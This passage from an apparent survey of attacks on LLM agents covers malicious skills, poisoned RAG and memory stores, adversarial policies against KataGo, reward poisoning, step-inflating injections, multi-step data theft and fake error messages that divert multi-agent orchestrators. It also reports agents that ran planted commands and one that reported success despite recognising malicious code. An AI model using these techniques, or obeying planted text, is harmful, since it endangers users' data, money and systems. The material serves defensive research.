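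All these counts probably miss some malicious skills. When Liu and colleagues reviewed a sample of the suspicious skills they had not confirmed as malicious, 93% contained triggers that never went off during the one-minute test. ClawHub removes malicious skills once it finds them, and by July only 23 of Zhao and colleagues' 627 were still identifiable there.

The number of malicious skills is also a poor measure of the number of victims. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found that the most popular tenth of ClawHub skills received 47% of all downloads, while 78% of skills had no stars or comments. A malicious skill does no harm if nobody installs it, but a user who finds an obscure skill can seldom rely on other people having checked it.

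### Why scanning the code is not enough

Security companies have long searched software packages for dangerous code, but the dangerous part of a skill is often its written instructions. Liu and colleagues identified 632 vulnerabilities in the 157 malicious skills they studied, 84.2% of them in SKILL.md and only 8.5% in executable code. A program can search code for a function that sends files elsewhere, but an instruction telling an agent to do the same thing, or not to mention it, can be worded in many ways. In *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) report that more than half of the skills they found on ClawHub contained no executable code.

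Reading a skill's instructions and code separately can also miss an attack. Zhao and colleagues describe a presentation skill whose instructions require the agent to run a "backup" script after each edit. That sounds routine, and the script uploads whatever file it receives to an outside server, as many legitimate scripts do. A reader has to combine the two to see that the skill sends the user's finished presentation to a stranger. Two scanners that relied on fixed rules classed the skill as harmless.

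Zhao and colleagues built a scanner to detect such combinations. It uses a language model to translate the instructions into simple program steps, connects these to the steps in the scripts, and traces where private data goes. On a test set that was half malicious, it caught 95% of the malicious skills, and 80% of its warnings were correct. On the real registry, reviewers confirmed only a quarter of its warnings, largely because malicious skills are much rarer there. Registries' existing checks are also unreliable. *MalSkills* found 262 of its malicious skills in registries that already ran security checks, and Xiong and Zhang report that three scanners gave conflicting results for 38% of the skills they all covered.

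Legitimate skills can also be dangerous. A travel skill might tell the agent to run a script with a city's name as input, and an attacker might plant a computer command where a web page should give the city. Li and colleagues tried this kind of attack on 200 skills with suspected flaws. The agent ran the planted command in 48.5% of them, but the command reached a flaw in the skill itself in only 5.0%. In nearly all the other cases where the command ran, the agent's command line ran it before the skill started, so fixing the skill's code would not have prevented the attack.

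## Poisoned memory and document stores

An agent's context can hold a limited amount of text, so agents keep most of their information in external stores and look up what each task needs. A support agent might search a company's manuals, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A personal assistant might keep notes on its user's preferences and on how it handled earlier tasks. An attacker who gets a false entry into one of these stores can influence the agent's future tasks.

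### How an agent recalls a stored entry

Agents recall stored entries much as they shortlist tools. A program called an embedder turns each saved entry and each new request into a vector, and the agent's software ranks the entries by their cosine similarity to the request. The software then copies the $k$ highest-scoring entries into the agent's context.

As a toy example, suppose each vector counts a text's words about a supplier called Harlow, paying and accounts, in that order. A user's request, "Pay Harlow's latest invoice to its usual account", has the vector (1, 2, 1).

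| Stored entry | Vector | Similarity to the request |
|---|---|---|
| Planted: "Pay any Harlow invoice to account 9876" | (1, 2, 1) | 1.00 |
| Honest: "Harlow wants each invoice paid within 30 days" | (1, 2, 0) | 0.91 |
| Honest: "Harlow's account number, checked by phone with Harlow: 1234" | (2, 0, 1) | 0.55 |
| Honest: "Priya looks after the Northgate account" | (0, 0, 1) | 0.41 |

If $k$ is 2 and there is no planted entry, the agent receives the payment terms and the correct account number. The planted entry pushes the correct number into third place, so the only account number the agent sees is the attacker's, and it has no other number to compare it with.

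### Two conditions for a poisoned entry

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, set out two conditions that a planted text has to meet. The search must return it for the target request, and it must then change what the model does. If $T_k(q)$ is the set of entries that the search returns, $p$ is the planted one and $a^*$ is the output the attacker wants, the conditions are

$$p \in T_k(q) \quad \text{and} \quad \text{LLM}\big(q,\ T_k(q)\big) = a^*$$

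Texts that met only one condition mostly failed. The search always found planted copies of the question itself, but they worked only 3% of the time because they contained no false answer. Strings that a program had tuned to force the false answer worked 2% of the time because the search never returned them. Plain false passages worked 69% of the time, since a passage on the right subject often resembles the question anyway. *MemVenom* (2026) found that its attack on web agents that store images as well as text also depends on retrieval. The attack largely failed without the part designed to get the planted memory recalled.

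### Planting documents in a collection

The attacker in PoisonedRAG can add texts to a collection, for example by editing Wikipedia pages that the collection copies, but cannot read the collection or query the agent's model. For each target question, the attacker chooses a false answer and has a language model write short passages supporting it until a model that reads only the latest passage gives that answer. This took about two attempts on average. The attacker then puts the question in front of the passage so that the text closely matches the question and is likely to be retrieved.

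Zou and colleagues added five such texts per question to a collection of 2.68 million. PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, then gave the false answer to 97% of the target questions. So few texts were enough because the system retrieved only five for each question, and nearly all of those were the attacker's. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that the attack works only when poisoned texts outnumber correct ones among those retrieved.

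### A phrase that calls up planted memories

Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentPoison*, designed planted memories that stay out of the way until a request contains a particular phrase, called a trigger. Their attacker can add a few memories to the store and inspect the embedder. A program starts from a phrase related to the agent's work and keeps swapping words in it to lower

$$-\frac{1}{N|Q|}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{|Q|}\|z_j - c_n\| \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{|Q|}\sum_{j=1}^{|Q|}\|z_j - \bar{z}\|$$

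Here $z_j$ is the vector of the $j$-th of $|Q|$ sample requests, each with the trigger added, $\bar{z}$ is the average of these vectors, and $c_1$ to $c_N$ are the centres of $N$ clusters of ordinary entries. The left-hand term falls as requests with the trigger move away from ordinary entries, and the right-hand term falls as these requests move closer to one another. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. The planted memories also contain the trigger, so they end up in the same otherwise empty region, and any request with the trigger retrieves them. Other constraints keep the trigger readable and favour triggers that lead to the harmful action.

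Chen and colleagues planted 20 memories among about 23,000 in a driving agent, 4 among 10,000 in a question-answering agent and 2 among about 700 in an agent for health records. On average, the agent recalled only planted memories in 81% of requests with the trigger, and the attack had its intended effect in 63%. The paper's headline success rate of over 80% is therefore closer to the rate of recall than to the rate of harm. Accuracy on requests without the trigger fell by less than one percentage point, so ordinary use would reveal little about the attack. But the attack works only if the user's request contains the trigger, which an outsider cannot easily arrange.

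### Getting the agent to write the poison

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* that an attacker may not need direct access to the store. Their attack, MINJA, requires only an ordinary account on an agent whose users share one memory. The agent saves each request with its own reasoning and later recalls similar cases as worked examples, so the attacker tries to make it save a bad example.

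Suppose the attacker wants questions about patient A to return patient B's records. The attack takes several rounds:

1. The attacker asks a normal question about patient A and adds a false explanation that A's data is now in B's file.
2. The agent repeats the explanation in its reasoning, looks up B and saves the case.
3. The attacker asks again with a shorter explanation. The agent now recalls the saved case and copies its reasoning, so it needs less prompting.
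4. The attacker keeps shortening the explanation until none is left.

The memory then contains a normal-looking question about patient A, followed by reasoning that leads to patient B. When a doctor asks about patient A, the agent retrieves this example and is likely to follow it.

In tests on GPT-4 or GPT-4o agents for health records, shopping and exam questions, 98.2% of the attack questions produced the bad reasoning. The agents later repeated that reasoning for 76.8% of the victims' questions, with averages from 57% on one set of patient records to 99% for a shopping agent. The poisoned share was far larger than in the other two attacks because most tests mixed 15 attack questions with 50 ordinary ones.

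### Memory features in current assistants

*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises earlier work for assuming that attackers have unrealistic access to the agent or its memory. Newer tests assume an outside attacker who can only write content that the agent will read.

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) studied assistants that save facts about their users. The attacker hides text in a document, and that text leads the assistant to save a false fact, such as that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a certain address. The false memory remains in later conversations that don't include the document. The researchers measured saving, recall and use separately. The table shows their results for false memories meant to change the assistant's actions, in tests where the assistant itself decided what to save and the later request was on a related subject.

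| Model | Saved the false memory | Recalled it once saved | Acted on it once recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.5% | 95% | 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 95% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 95% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% |

Pulipaka and colleagues report that the whole chain succeeded between 3% and 66% of the time, depending on the model. The models differed most in what they saved. Claude refused outright to save the false memory more often than the other models did, but it still saved 64.2% of the false memories about preferences and beliefs. The other models saved at least 88.6% of them. When the later request was on an unrelated subject, the search recalled only 13% to 18% of the false memories about actions.

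The researchers also tried some of the attacks on the public ChatGPT, Claude and Kimi websites. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi in 22 of 25. The researchers chose these cases from attacks that had already succeeded, so the results show that real products have this weakness, but not how often a new attack would work. The software around a model also affects how often it saves false memories. GPT-5.5 saved far fewer when the researchers gave it a memory set-up modelled on Claude's or Gemini's.

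### Delayed activation

A false memory may have no effect until long after the agent saves it. For example, an agent might save a false account number for a supplier in March and use it in June. Truong-Le and colleagues catalogued 34 attacks on memory and retrieval, 31 of which take effect when the agent recalls the planted content. These counts cover published attacks and don't measure how common the attacks are in practice.

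Single-task tests cannot detect delayed attacks. The standard version of AgentDojo resets the agent's state after each task, so Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, had to build a version with linked requests to measure these attacks.

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) measured how much a single-task test can miss. They placed the attacker's text in one tool result, usually during the first task, and then gave the agent a series of ordinary tasks in new sessions. The agent ran on GPT-5.6-Luna, and they repeated the test with five open-source memory systems. When they tuned the text to the memory system Graphiti, the attack succeeded during the first task in only 4.3% of runs but in at least one later task in 30.1%. With Mem0, the figures were 9.7% and 39.8%.

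Filters that inspect entries as the agent saves them have a similar weakness. *MemPoison* (2026) reports that these filters are much less effective when entries are harmful only in combination or only in a particular later situation.

### Do crowded memories dilute the poison?

In a store in real use, planted entries compete with many legitimate ones to be among the few an agent retrieves. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, argue that this makes MINJA much less dangerous than it first appeared. Their version of the attack succeeded 62% of the time on a health-records agent running GPT-4o-mini with an empty memory. The rate fell to 6.7% when the memory already held six legitimate entries, two of them about the targeted patient, and a hospital's system would hold millions.

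The test was narrow, however. It used one pair of patients and two attack questions, and the agent compared texts by counting spelling differences rather than by meaning. Doubling the number of attack questions made little difference, but recalling more entries raised the success rate, which reached 38% when the agent recalled all ten entries then in the store.

*MEMSAD* (2026) also supports dilution, at least for MINJA. It retested older attacks on a memory with 1,000 entries. The search returned MINJA's entries for 14% of requests, and they never produced the harmful action on GPT-4o-mini. It returned AgentPoison's entries every time a request contained the trigger, and they produced the harmful action 20% of the time.

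Dong and colleagues had already found that the effect depends on the data. Raising the number of ordinary questions from 25 to 100 reduced MINJA's success from 68.9% to 31.1% on one set of patient records, but it stayed above 80% on another set and in the shopping agent. They suggest that questions in the first set are short and alike, so ordinary questions about other patients compete with the planted ones. PoisonedRAG succeeded in a collection of millions of texts, so the size of a store seems to matter less than how many honest entries closely resemble the request. If an agent has dealt with a supplier only once, it has few honest entries about that supplier to compete with a planted one.

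Yang and colleagues provide the best test of crowding on a current model. Before the attack, they filled each memory with about 50 sessions of harmless conversation, then ran an average of about 22 tasks.

| Memory system | Later tasks affected | Runs with at least one affected task |
|---|---|---|
| Memora | 5.3% | 45.2% |
| A-MEM | 4.7% | 31.5% |
| Mem0 | 2.6% | 21.8% |
| Graphiti | 1.5% | 12.9% |
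| Letta | 0% | 0% |

All five systems did better than they had without the extra history. Letta improved most, with the share of later tasks affected falling from about 15% to none, possibly because the existing memories kept the attacker's text out of the core notes that it supplies with every task. But with Memora, a single poisoned tool result still affected nearly half of the runs. Dilution lowers the risk for each task, but the risk can still add up over the many tasks that an agent in daily use performs.

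### Cleaning up afterwards

Researchers have given little attention to repair. Of the 452 safeguards that Truong-Le and colleagues catalogued, 14 remove or correct compromised content and 2 deal with recovery after an incident.

Deleting the original false entry is often not enough, because the agent may have written new entries based on it. When Yang and colleagues tuned the attacker's text, between 37% and 63% of later recalls of the poison included such newer entries, depending on the memory system. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that traces can also survive in summaries, search indexes and copies, and reappear after an apparent clean-up. Other agents' memories may hold copies too. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) therefore argues that a rollback should cover everything derived from the bad entry, although in practice a rollback can cover only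 what someone has found.

Detecting poisoned entries by their content is unreliable because a false account number looks much like a true one. *memorywire* (2026) planted 30 poisoned entries and scored clean-up methods from 0 to 1 on whether they removed the poison, kept useful memories and stopped the poison from returning. A set of detectors that look for suspicious content scored 0.036. Sunil and colleagues also got poor results when they asked models to rate each entry's trustworthiness. GPT-4o-mini rejected all 23 entries it evaluated, including harmless ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 82 entries with a perfect score, but 54 of them were poisoned.

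Records of where each entry came from are more useful, because they let an operator remove everything from an untrusted source. But *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) points out that a digital signature proves only which component wrote an entry, and a hijacked plugin can sign false ones. MINJA poses a related problem because the agent itself writes the entries, so the record would have to show whose request led to each one.

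*MemAudit* (2026) presents another method, which starts with a harmful output and estimates how much each memory contributed to it. Removing the most suspicious memories made the MINJA attack substantially less successful, but the method can't be used until someone notices the harm.

Clean-up can also destroy legitimate memories. *MemSecBench* (2026) tested 24 combinations of agent software, memory and model. Clean-up removed the poison in 86.3% of the cases where the attack had taken hold, but it also preserved the necessary legitimate memories in only 56.1%. In *memorywire*'s tests, the hardest entries were otherwise true memories that contained false directives. No automatic method removed the directives without also losing the true part, so *memorywire*'s tool sets these entries aside for a person to review.

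Deleting poisoned memories may not correct the task they disrupted. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes an agent with three false memories about the label on a web page's button. Several repair methods deleted all three, but the agent still gave a wrong answer. It gave the right answer only when the repair also replayed the affected steps of the task.

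## Exploiting weaknesses in learned strategies and decision loops

False memories, forged records and slanted reviews mislead an agent about the world. An attacker can also exploit how an agent makes decisions, even if everything the agent observes is true.

The clearest examples come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent attempts a task many times and gradually adjusts its policy, the rule that turns its observations into actions, to earn more reward. The agent becomes good at handling the situations it meets in training, so an attacker looks for one it rarely met.

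### Training against a fixed opponent

An adversarial policy is a strategy trained to beat one particular opponent by exploiting that opponent's errors. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, describe a game between an adversary $\alpha$ and a victim $v$. In each state $s$ the players choose actions $a_\alpha$ and $a_v$, and $T$ gives the probability of each possible next state $s'$. Finding a good strategy is normally hard because the other player can adapt. But companies often test a policy and then freeze it, so the victim's policy $\pi_v$ stays the same. The attacker can then treat the victim as part of the environment:

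$$T_\alpha(s' \mid s, a_\alpha) = \sum_{a_v} \pi_v(a_v \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a_\alpha, a_v)$$

What remains is an ordinary reward-maximisation problem with a single player. The attacker looks for the policy $\pi_\alpha$ that achieves

$$\max_{\pi_\alpha}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R_\alpha\big(s_t, a_{\alpha,t}, s_{t+1}\big)\right]$$

where $R_\alpha$ is the attacker's reward, for example for winning, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Standard reinforcement-learning software can solve this. The attacker has to play against the victim many times but does not need to see its internal workings.

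Gleave and colleagues trained adversaries to exploit the learned strategies of simulated robots. In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The runner had trained for at least 680 million time steps, while the adversarial blocker trained for 20 million, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. The adversarial blocker won 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. It never stood up but lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without any contact.

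To find out why, the researchers hid the blocker's real position from the runner and showed it a fixed, typical one. The blinded runner did worse against the normal blocker, which now won 78% of games, but it won 99% of games against the adversary. The adversary had therefore been winning through what the runner saw, even though the runner saw its opponent accurately. Blockers that moved randomly or not at all also looked unfamiliar but won less than 1% of games, so the adversary had found behavior that was particularly damaging for the runner to see.

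The attack worked poorly on four-legged robots, whose position takes fewer numbers to describe, so Gleave and colleagues concluded that agents with more detailed observations are easier to attack. But in *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lim and Soh (2022) found that policies remained vulnerable even when their observations were simple and complete.

Retraining the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. The researchers then trained a new adversary against the retrained runner, and it won at least as often as the first had, this time by tripping the runner up.

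### Beating a superhuman Go program

The simulated robots were worse than people at their games, so their weaknesses might have come from limited skill. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. Players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. Both players see the whole board, so an opponent cannot show KataGo anything false.

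KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. A search then looks ahead through possible continuations, and more "visits" per move mean a deeper search. KataGo learned by playing against itself, while the adversary learned by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, since it was meant to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It began with random play, so Wang and colleagues first matched it against early versions of KataGo, then later ones, and finally versions that searched more deeply.

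The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing its turn too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules for computer Go. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and its training used 0.13% as much compute as KataGo's. A simple rule against early passing stopped the attack completely. Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against KataGo with this rule in place, using 14% as much compute as KataGo's training. The new adversary exploited a much deeper flaw, and its attack also worked when they removed the rule.

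| KataGo's search per move | Games played | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 4,096 search visits per move is already much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million visits, a move can take over an hour, so deeper search is not a practical defence.

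The adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture. The adversary otherwise plays so badly that almost any amateur can beat it, although KataGo beats professionals.

People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the paper's authors, learned it from records of the adversary's games. Without a computer's help, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Other people have since used the trick against KataGo and four other strong programs. Two of those four were Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, against which the adversary, trained only on KataGo, won 6.1% and 3.5% of games. The weakness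 was therefore more widespread than the adversary's win rates suggested.

### Attempts to harden Go programs

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions containing such rings. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games, even when KataGo searched only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then gave the adversary about 50% more training, and it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games against the same version of KataGo at 4,096 visits per move.

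Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and two further defences by training new adversaries against each. One defence consisted of nine rounds of training an adversary and then retraining KataGo. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

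| Defended program | Its search per move | Won by a new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 512 visits | 91% |
| KataGo trained on ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 visits | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 65,536 visits | 42% |
| Transformer | 65,536 visits | 78% |

Most of these adversaries still captured rings, but the one that won 91% had found a different flaw. It got KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rule against repetition stopped KataGo from recapturing. The transformer result matters because one theory was that the ring flaw came from convolutional networks, which might assess a group's safety too locally. Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play, since a program that plays only itself has little reason to explore strategies it would never choose.

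The defences did increase the compute needed for an attack. Another adversary, trained against the nine-round program with less than 5% of that program's training compute, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Across the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as training against them. Retraining still failed because the defences did not carry over to new variations of the attacks, even ones that look trivial to a person.

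These tests only cover KataGo versions up to May 2024, so they do not measure how well current versions resist attack. Methods that find failures with less computation would help defenders cover more variations. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one such method, MADRID, which searches for situations that an agent handles badly and does not require training an adversary.

### Poisoning the reward

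KataGo and the robots were no longer learning when they were attacked. If an agent keeps learning while in use, an attacker can also corrupt the feedback it learns from, an attack called reward poisoning.

Suppose an agent books deliveries and learns from customer ratings between 0 and 1 which of two couriers to use. After 40 ratings each, courier A averages 0.8 and courier B averages 0.6, so the agent prefers A. If an attacker submits $m$ false ratings of 0 for A, its average becomes

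$$\frac{40 \times 0.8}{40 + m}$$

With 14 false ratings, A's average falls to 0.59 and the agent switches to B. Three more honest ratings of 0.8 would put A ahead again, but an agent that always books the courier with the higher average will never collect them, so the damage can last long after the attacker has stopped. Occasionally trying the other courier would let the agent recover, though some deliveries would be worse in the meantime.

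A language model can learn from rewards without any change to its parameters. If its context lists earlier attempts and their scores, it can repeat what scored well, so false scores can steer it. A false score could come from a customer's rating, a rigged test or another model's assessment. Most memory attacks plant false facts, but here the record of what the agent did may be entirely accurate. Clearing the context ends the influence of the false scores, unless the agent's software has saved them or the agent has stored lessons drawn from them.

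### Keeping a language-model agent busy

A language-model agent also has to decide when its task is done. Attackers can exploit this decision to waste time and money, often without changing the final answer.

Early attacks told the agent to repeat itself. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Agents*, added such an instruction to users' requests in 144 simulated tasks and called the effect malfunction amplification. An agent running GPT-3.5 Turbo failed 59.4% of the tasks, up from 15.3% without the attack. With GPT-4, failures rose from 9.1% to 32.1%. The attack was much less effective when it came from an outsider, who cannot edit the user's request. On a working email agent, the instruction succeeded 90% of the time when placed in the request but 20% when placed in an incoming email. It never worked when placed in a spreadsheet file. These models are long out of date, and newer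 attacks are less crude.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *LoopTrap*, planted text that makes an agent treat its work as incomplete. The text might claim that the agent has covered only 60% of a subject, or that experts always check at least ten sources. Some versions give a made-up score for thoroughness, which resembles reward poisoning but works by persuasion within a single task. Across eight models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, fixed texts made agents take 2.3 times as many steps on average. LoopTrap tests which kinds of pressure work on a model and tailors the text to them, which raised the average to 3.6 times. Tasks with a checkable answer, such as a maths problem, were more resistant than open-ended ones. The citation loops in the POTEMKIN tests also wasted agents' effort, but with invented papers.

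A tool can also prolong an agent's work. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) altered tool servers to respond to each call with a progress notice and a request for another call containing a long, pointless list. After a set number of calls, the server returned the correct result. With Llama 3.3 70B, 96.2% of attacks on one benchmark prolonged the task and still left the final answer correct. The success rate on the same tasks without an attack was 98.1%, so checking only the final answers would reveal almost nothing wrong.

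*OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that keeps an agent working with a tool whose reports are true. The attacker is a customer of a business-software company that charges a flat subscription and pays for the agent's model itself. The customer submits a tool that reports whether the company's staff directory has finished synchronising, then asks the agent to create a chat channel and, before finishing, confirm that synchronisation is complete. On a quiet system, the tool soon reports that it is, and the agent stops. On a busy system, new changes keep arriving, so the tool keeps reporting that work is pending and the agent keeps checking. In all three repetitions of one test, tool calls rose from 5 to 200, the maximum allowed.

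*OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that makes a model generate more reasoning rather than take more steps. The attacker hides an unrelated puzzle in a web page or document, with a reason for the model to solve it before answering the user. The hardest puzzles did not produce the most reasoning. Sudokus used an average of 21,080 reasoning tokens across three models, while problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad used 8,923. Kumar and colleagues suggest that puzzles with many small, checkable steps lead a model to keep verifying its work and backtracking.

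| Attack | What the attacker controls | Measured increase |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Text the agent reads | Steps: 3.6 times on average, 25 times at most |
| Kumar and colleagues | Text the agent reads | Reasoning tokens in OpenAI's o1: 6 to 46 times, depending on the task |
| Zhou and colleagues | A tool server | Output tokens: 66 to 658 times, depending on the model and benchmark |
| Yu and colleagues | A tool and the user's request | Requests to other software: 94 times at most |

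The largest reported increases can be misleading. OverThink's 46-fold increase came from short factual questions on which o1 normally used 160 reasoning tokens. The attack raised o1's total to between 7,100 and 7,700 tokens on every kind of task, so the multiple is large mostly because these questions needed little reasoning before the attack. Yu and colleagues report a maximum from tasks they selected, and Zhou and colleagues ran their tests in a simulator.

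Newer models have not become more resistant to OverThink. Claude 3.7 used 1,710 reasoning tokens under attack, while Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, used 3,900. Those 3,900 tokens cost about 20 cents per question at the price Kumar and colleagues give for Fable 5, $50 per million tokens. The attack becomes expensive when many agents read the same page, or when one agent encounters puzzles throughout a long job. A puzzle in a skill file multiplied coding agents' reasoning by 2.8 to 12.7, and the programs they wrote still passed all their tests.

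### Harmful goals made of valid steps

OverServe also exposes a weakness in approving actions one at a time. The company reviews the tool's code, tests whether the tool can report completion and reviews the customer's request. All three checks can pass. A check on any single call could pass too, because asking once whether a directory is up to date is harmless and the harm comes from the 200 calls together.

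An attacker can use the same gap to steal data. Suppose an agent will refuse to send a customer list to a stranger. The attacker might instead get it to create a shared folder for an outside auditor, then to save the monthly reports there, and later to add customer details to the reports. Each step is ordinary office work, and the steps could arrive in separate messages days apart. If $c(a_i) = 1$ means that a reviewer approves action $a_i$, then approval of every step,

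$$c(a_1) = c(a_2) = \dots = c(a_n) = 1,$$

does not imply that the combined result is acceptable. The reviewer would have to keep track of who can open the folder and what it now contains.

Truong-Le and colleagues treat the manipulation of goals, tasks and plans as a separate class from prompt injection. The attacker changes the agent's choice of goal, its estimate of its progress or the way it plans. The two classes overlap in practice, since LoopTrap uses planted text to change an agent's estimate of its progress.

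### What Go implies for language-model agents

KataGo shows that high average skill does not guarantee good worst-case performance. Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should have been a favourable case for defenders, because the program is far better than any person, an opponent can only place a stone or pass, and a player can become harder to exploit without becoming weaker. A language-model agent accepts almost any text, so an attacker has far more options than in Go. Its model also usually stays fixed while attackers query it and refine their attempts, which is the main condition for the Go attack.

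But applying the KataGo result to language models is an argument by analogy, and the two cases differ in important ways. If self-play caused KataGo's blind spot, models that learn mainly from human writing may not share it. KataGo's attackers could also play huge numbers of practice games with a clear winner, while someone who plants text on a web page may never find out what the agent did. And KataGo has to make a move, whereas an agent can ask its user a question. The Go results are a good reason to test an agent's worst case directly, but we can't use them to predict how often attacks on it will succeed.

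Direct tests of language models show that resistance can fall from one release to the next. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) measured how often automated attacks got past the models' safeguards. The rate fell from 5.76% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.72% for Fable 5, then rose to 8.19% for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 also refused fewer requests, which explains much of its greater weakness to attacks that search for a working prompt, but not to simple persuasion.

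Training against an attacker has only partly worked in both language models and Go. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trained an attacking and a defending model against each other. On a Qwen model, this cut the success rate of one adaptive jailbreak method from 45.0% to 7.2% and of another from 61.6% to 25.3%. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that adapts its injections to the defence it faces, shows a similar limit in filters that look for malicious text, because the attacker can search for a new injection after each improvement. The defences that held up best in its tests restricted where a tool's inputs may come from. KataGo can't use a similar restriction, because its opponent's moves have to influence its own.

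## How a deception spreads from one agent to others

Many systems divide a task among several agents. One might read the user's email, another might make payments, and an orchestrator might decide which acts next. An attacker who can reach only the email agent may still influence the others, because they act on its output.

### How planted text becomes a colleague's report

Suppose an outsider emails a false account number for a supplier, Harlow. The mail-reading agent sees the whole email, including the unfamiliar sender and any odd wording, so it has some grounds for suspicion. It then reports to the orchestrator that Harlow has moved to account 9876. The orchestrator sees only this plain one-sentence answer to its own question, from an agent that the system's developer installed. The payment agent sees only the orchestrator's order to pay account 9876.

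*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) compares the spread of a deception to laundering. The misled agent is a confused deputy that passes the attacker's request to the rest of the system as the output of a trusted agent. The paper also distinguishes data, such as the text of a file, from metadata, such as error messages and progress reports. An orchestrator uses metadata to decide what to do next, and the system could not recover from failures if it ignored reports of them. An instruction on a web page to run a program is content to summarise, but a fellow agent's report that a file will open only when someone runs it looks like an obstacle to the user's task.

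An orchestrator that distrusted every report would have to redo the other agents' work. Labelling the reports takes less work. In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) put the sending agent's name in front of each message so that other agents would not mistake it for the user's words. On its own, this reduced the attacks' success rate by only 5%. The label identifies the agent that sent the message but doesn't show that the agent was passing on an outsider's text.

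### Diverting an orchestrator

Triedman and colleagues used false error messages to make multi-agent systems run an attacker's program. In the simplest version, the user asks to see a file that contains a fake error message. According to the message, access is denied and the file opens only if someone runs it as a program. The file-reading agent passes this on, the orchestrator treats it as a failed attempt, and the code-running agent runs the file. The attacker then controls the user's computer. In the web version, a page first gets the system to download the malicious file.

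The researchers tested three open-source frameworks for building such systems. The table gives the attack's success rate when all the agents ran on GPT-4o.

| System | Malicious web page | Malicious local file |
|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, orchestrator that keeps a task list | 58% | 97% |
| AutoGen, orchestrator without a task list | 65% | 95% |
| AutoGen, agents act in a fixed order | 73% | 87% |
| CrewAI, default orchestrator | 62% | 68% |
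| MetaGPT, data-analysis system | 90% | 8% |

The fixed-order system was also vulnerable, although it has no orchestrator to divert. Its agents still see part of one another's history, and the code-running agent always gets a turn.

When a user openly asked these systems to run such a program, GPT-4o refused 72% of the time and never ran it. Three well-known prompt injections also failed almost every time. The two Gemini 1.5 models, however, never refused the open request and ran the program in about 40% of attempts.

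The comparison by Triedman and colleagues supports the conclusion that a command disguised as an error message works much better than an undisguised one. It does not quite establish their own conclusion that the attack works even when the individual agents resist injection, because they ran the open requests and the older injections on the same multi-agent systems. They did not test a lone agent that could both read and run files, and it might have believed the same error message. All the models they tested date from 2024.

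The logs are better evidence that dividing the work can itself cause harm, because they include runs in which one agent noticed the danger but its warning did not stop the others. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write the malicious program. The file-reading agent then wrote its own version, with a note not to execute it, and a third agent executed it. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised the program as malicious and added warnings to the code, but it reported success to the orchestrator, which told it to run the program.

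### Prompts that copy themselves

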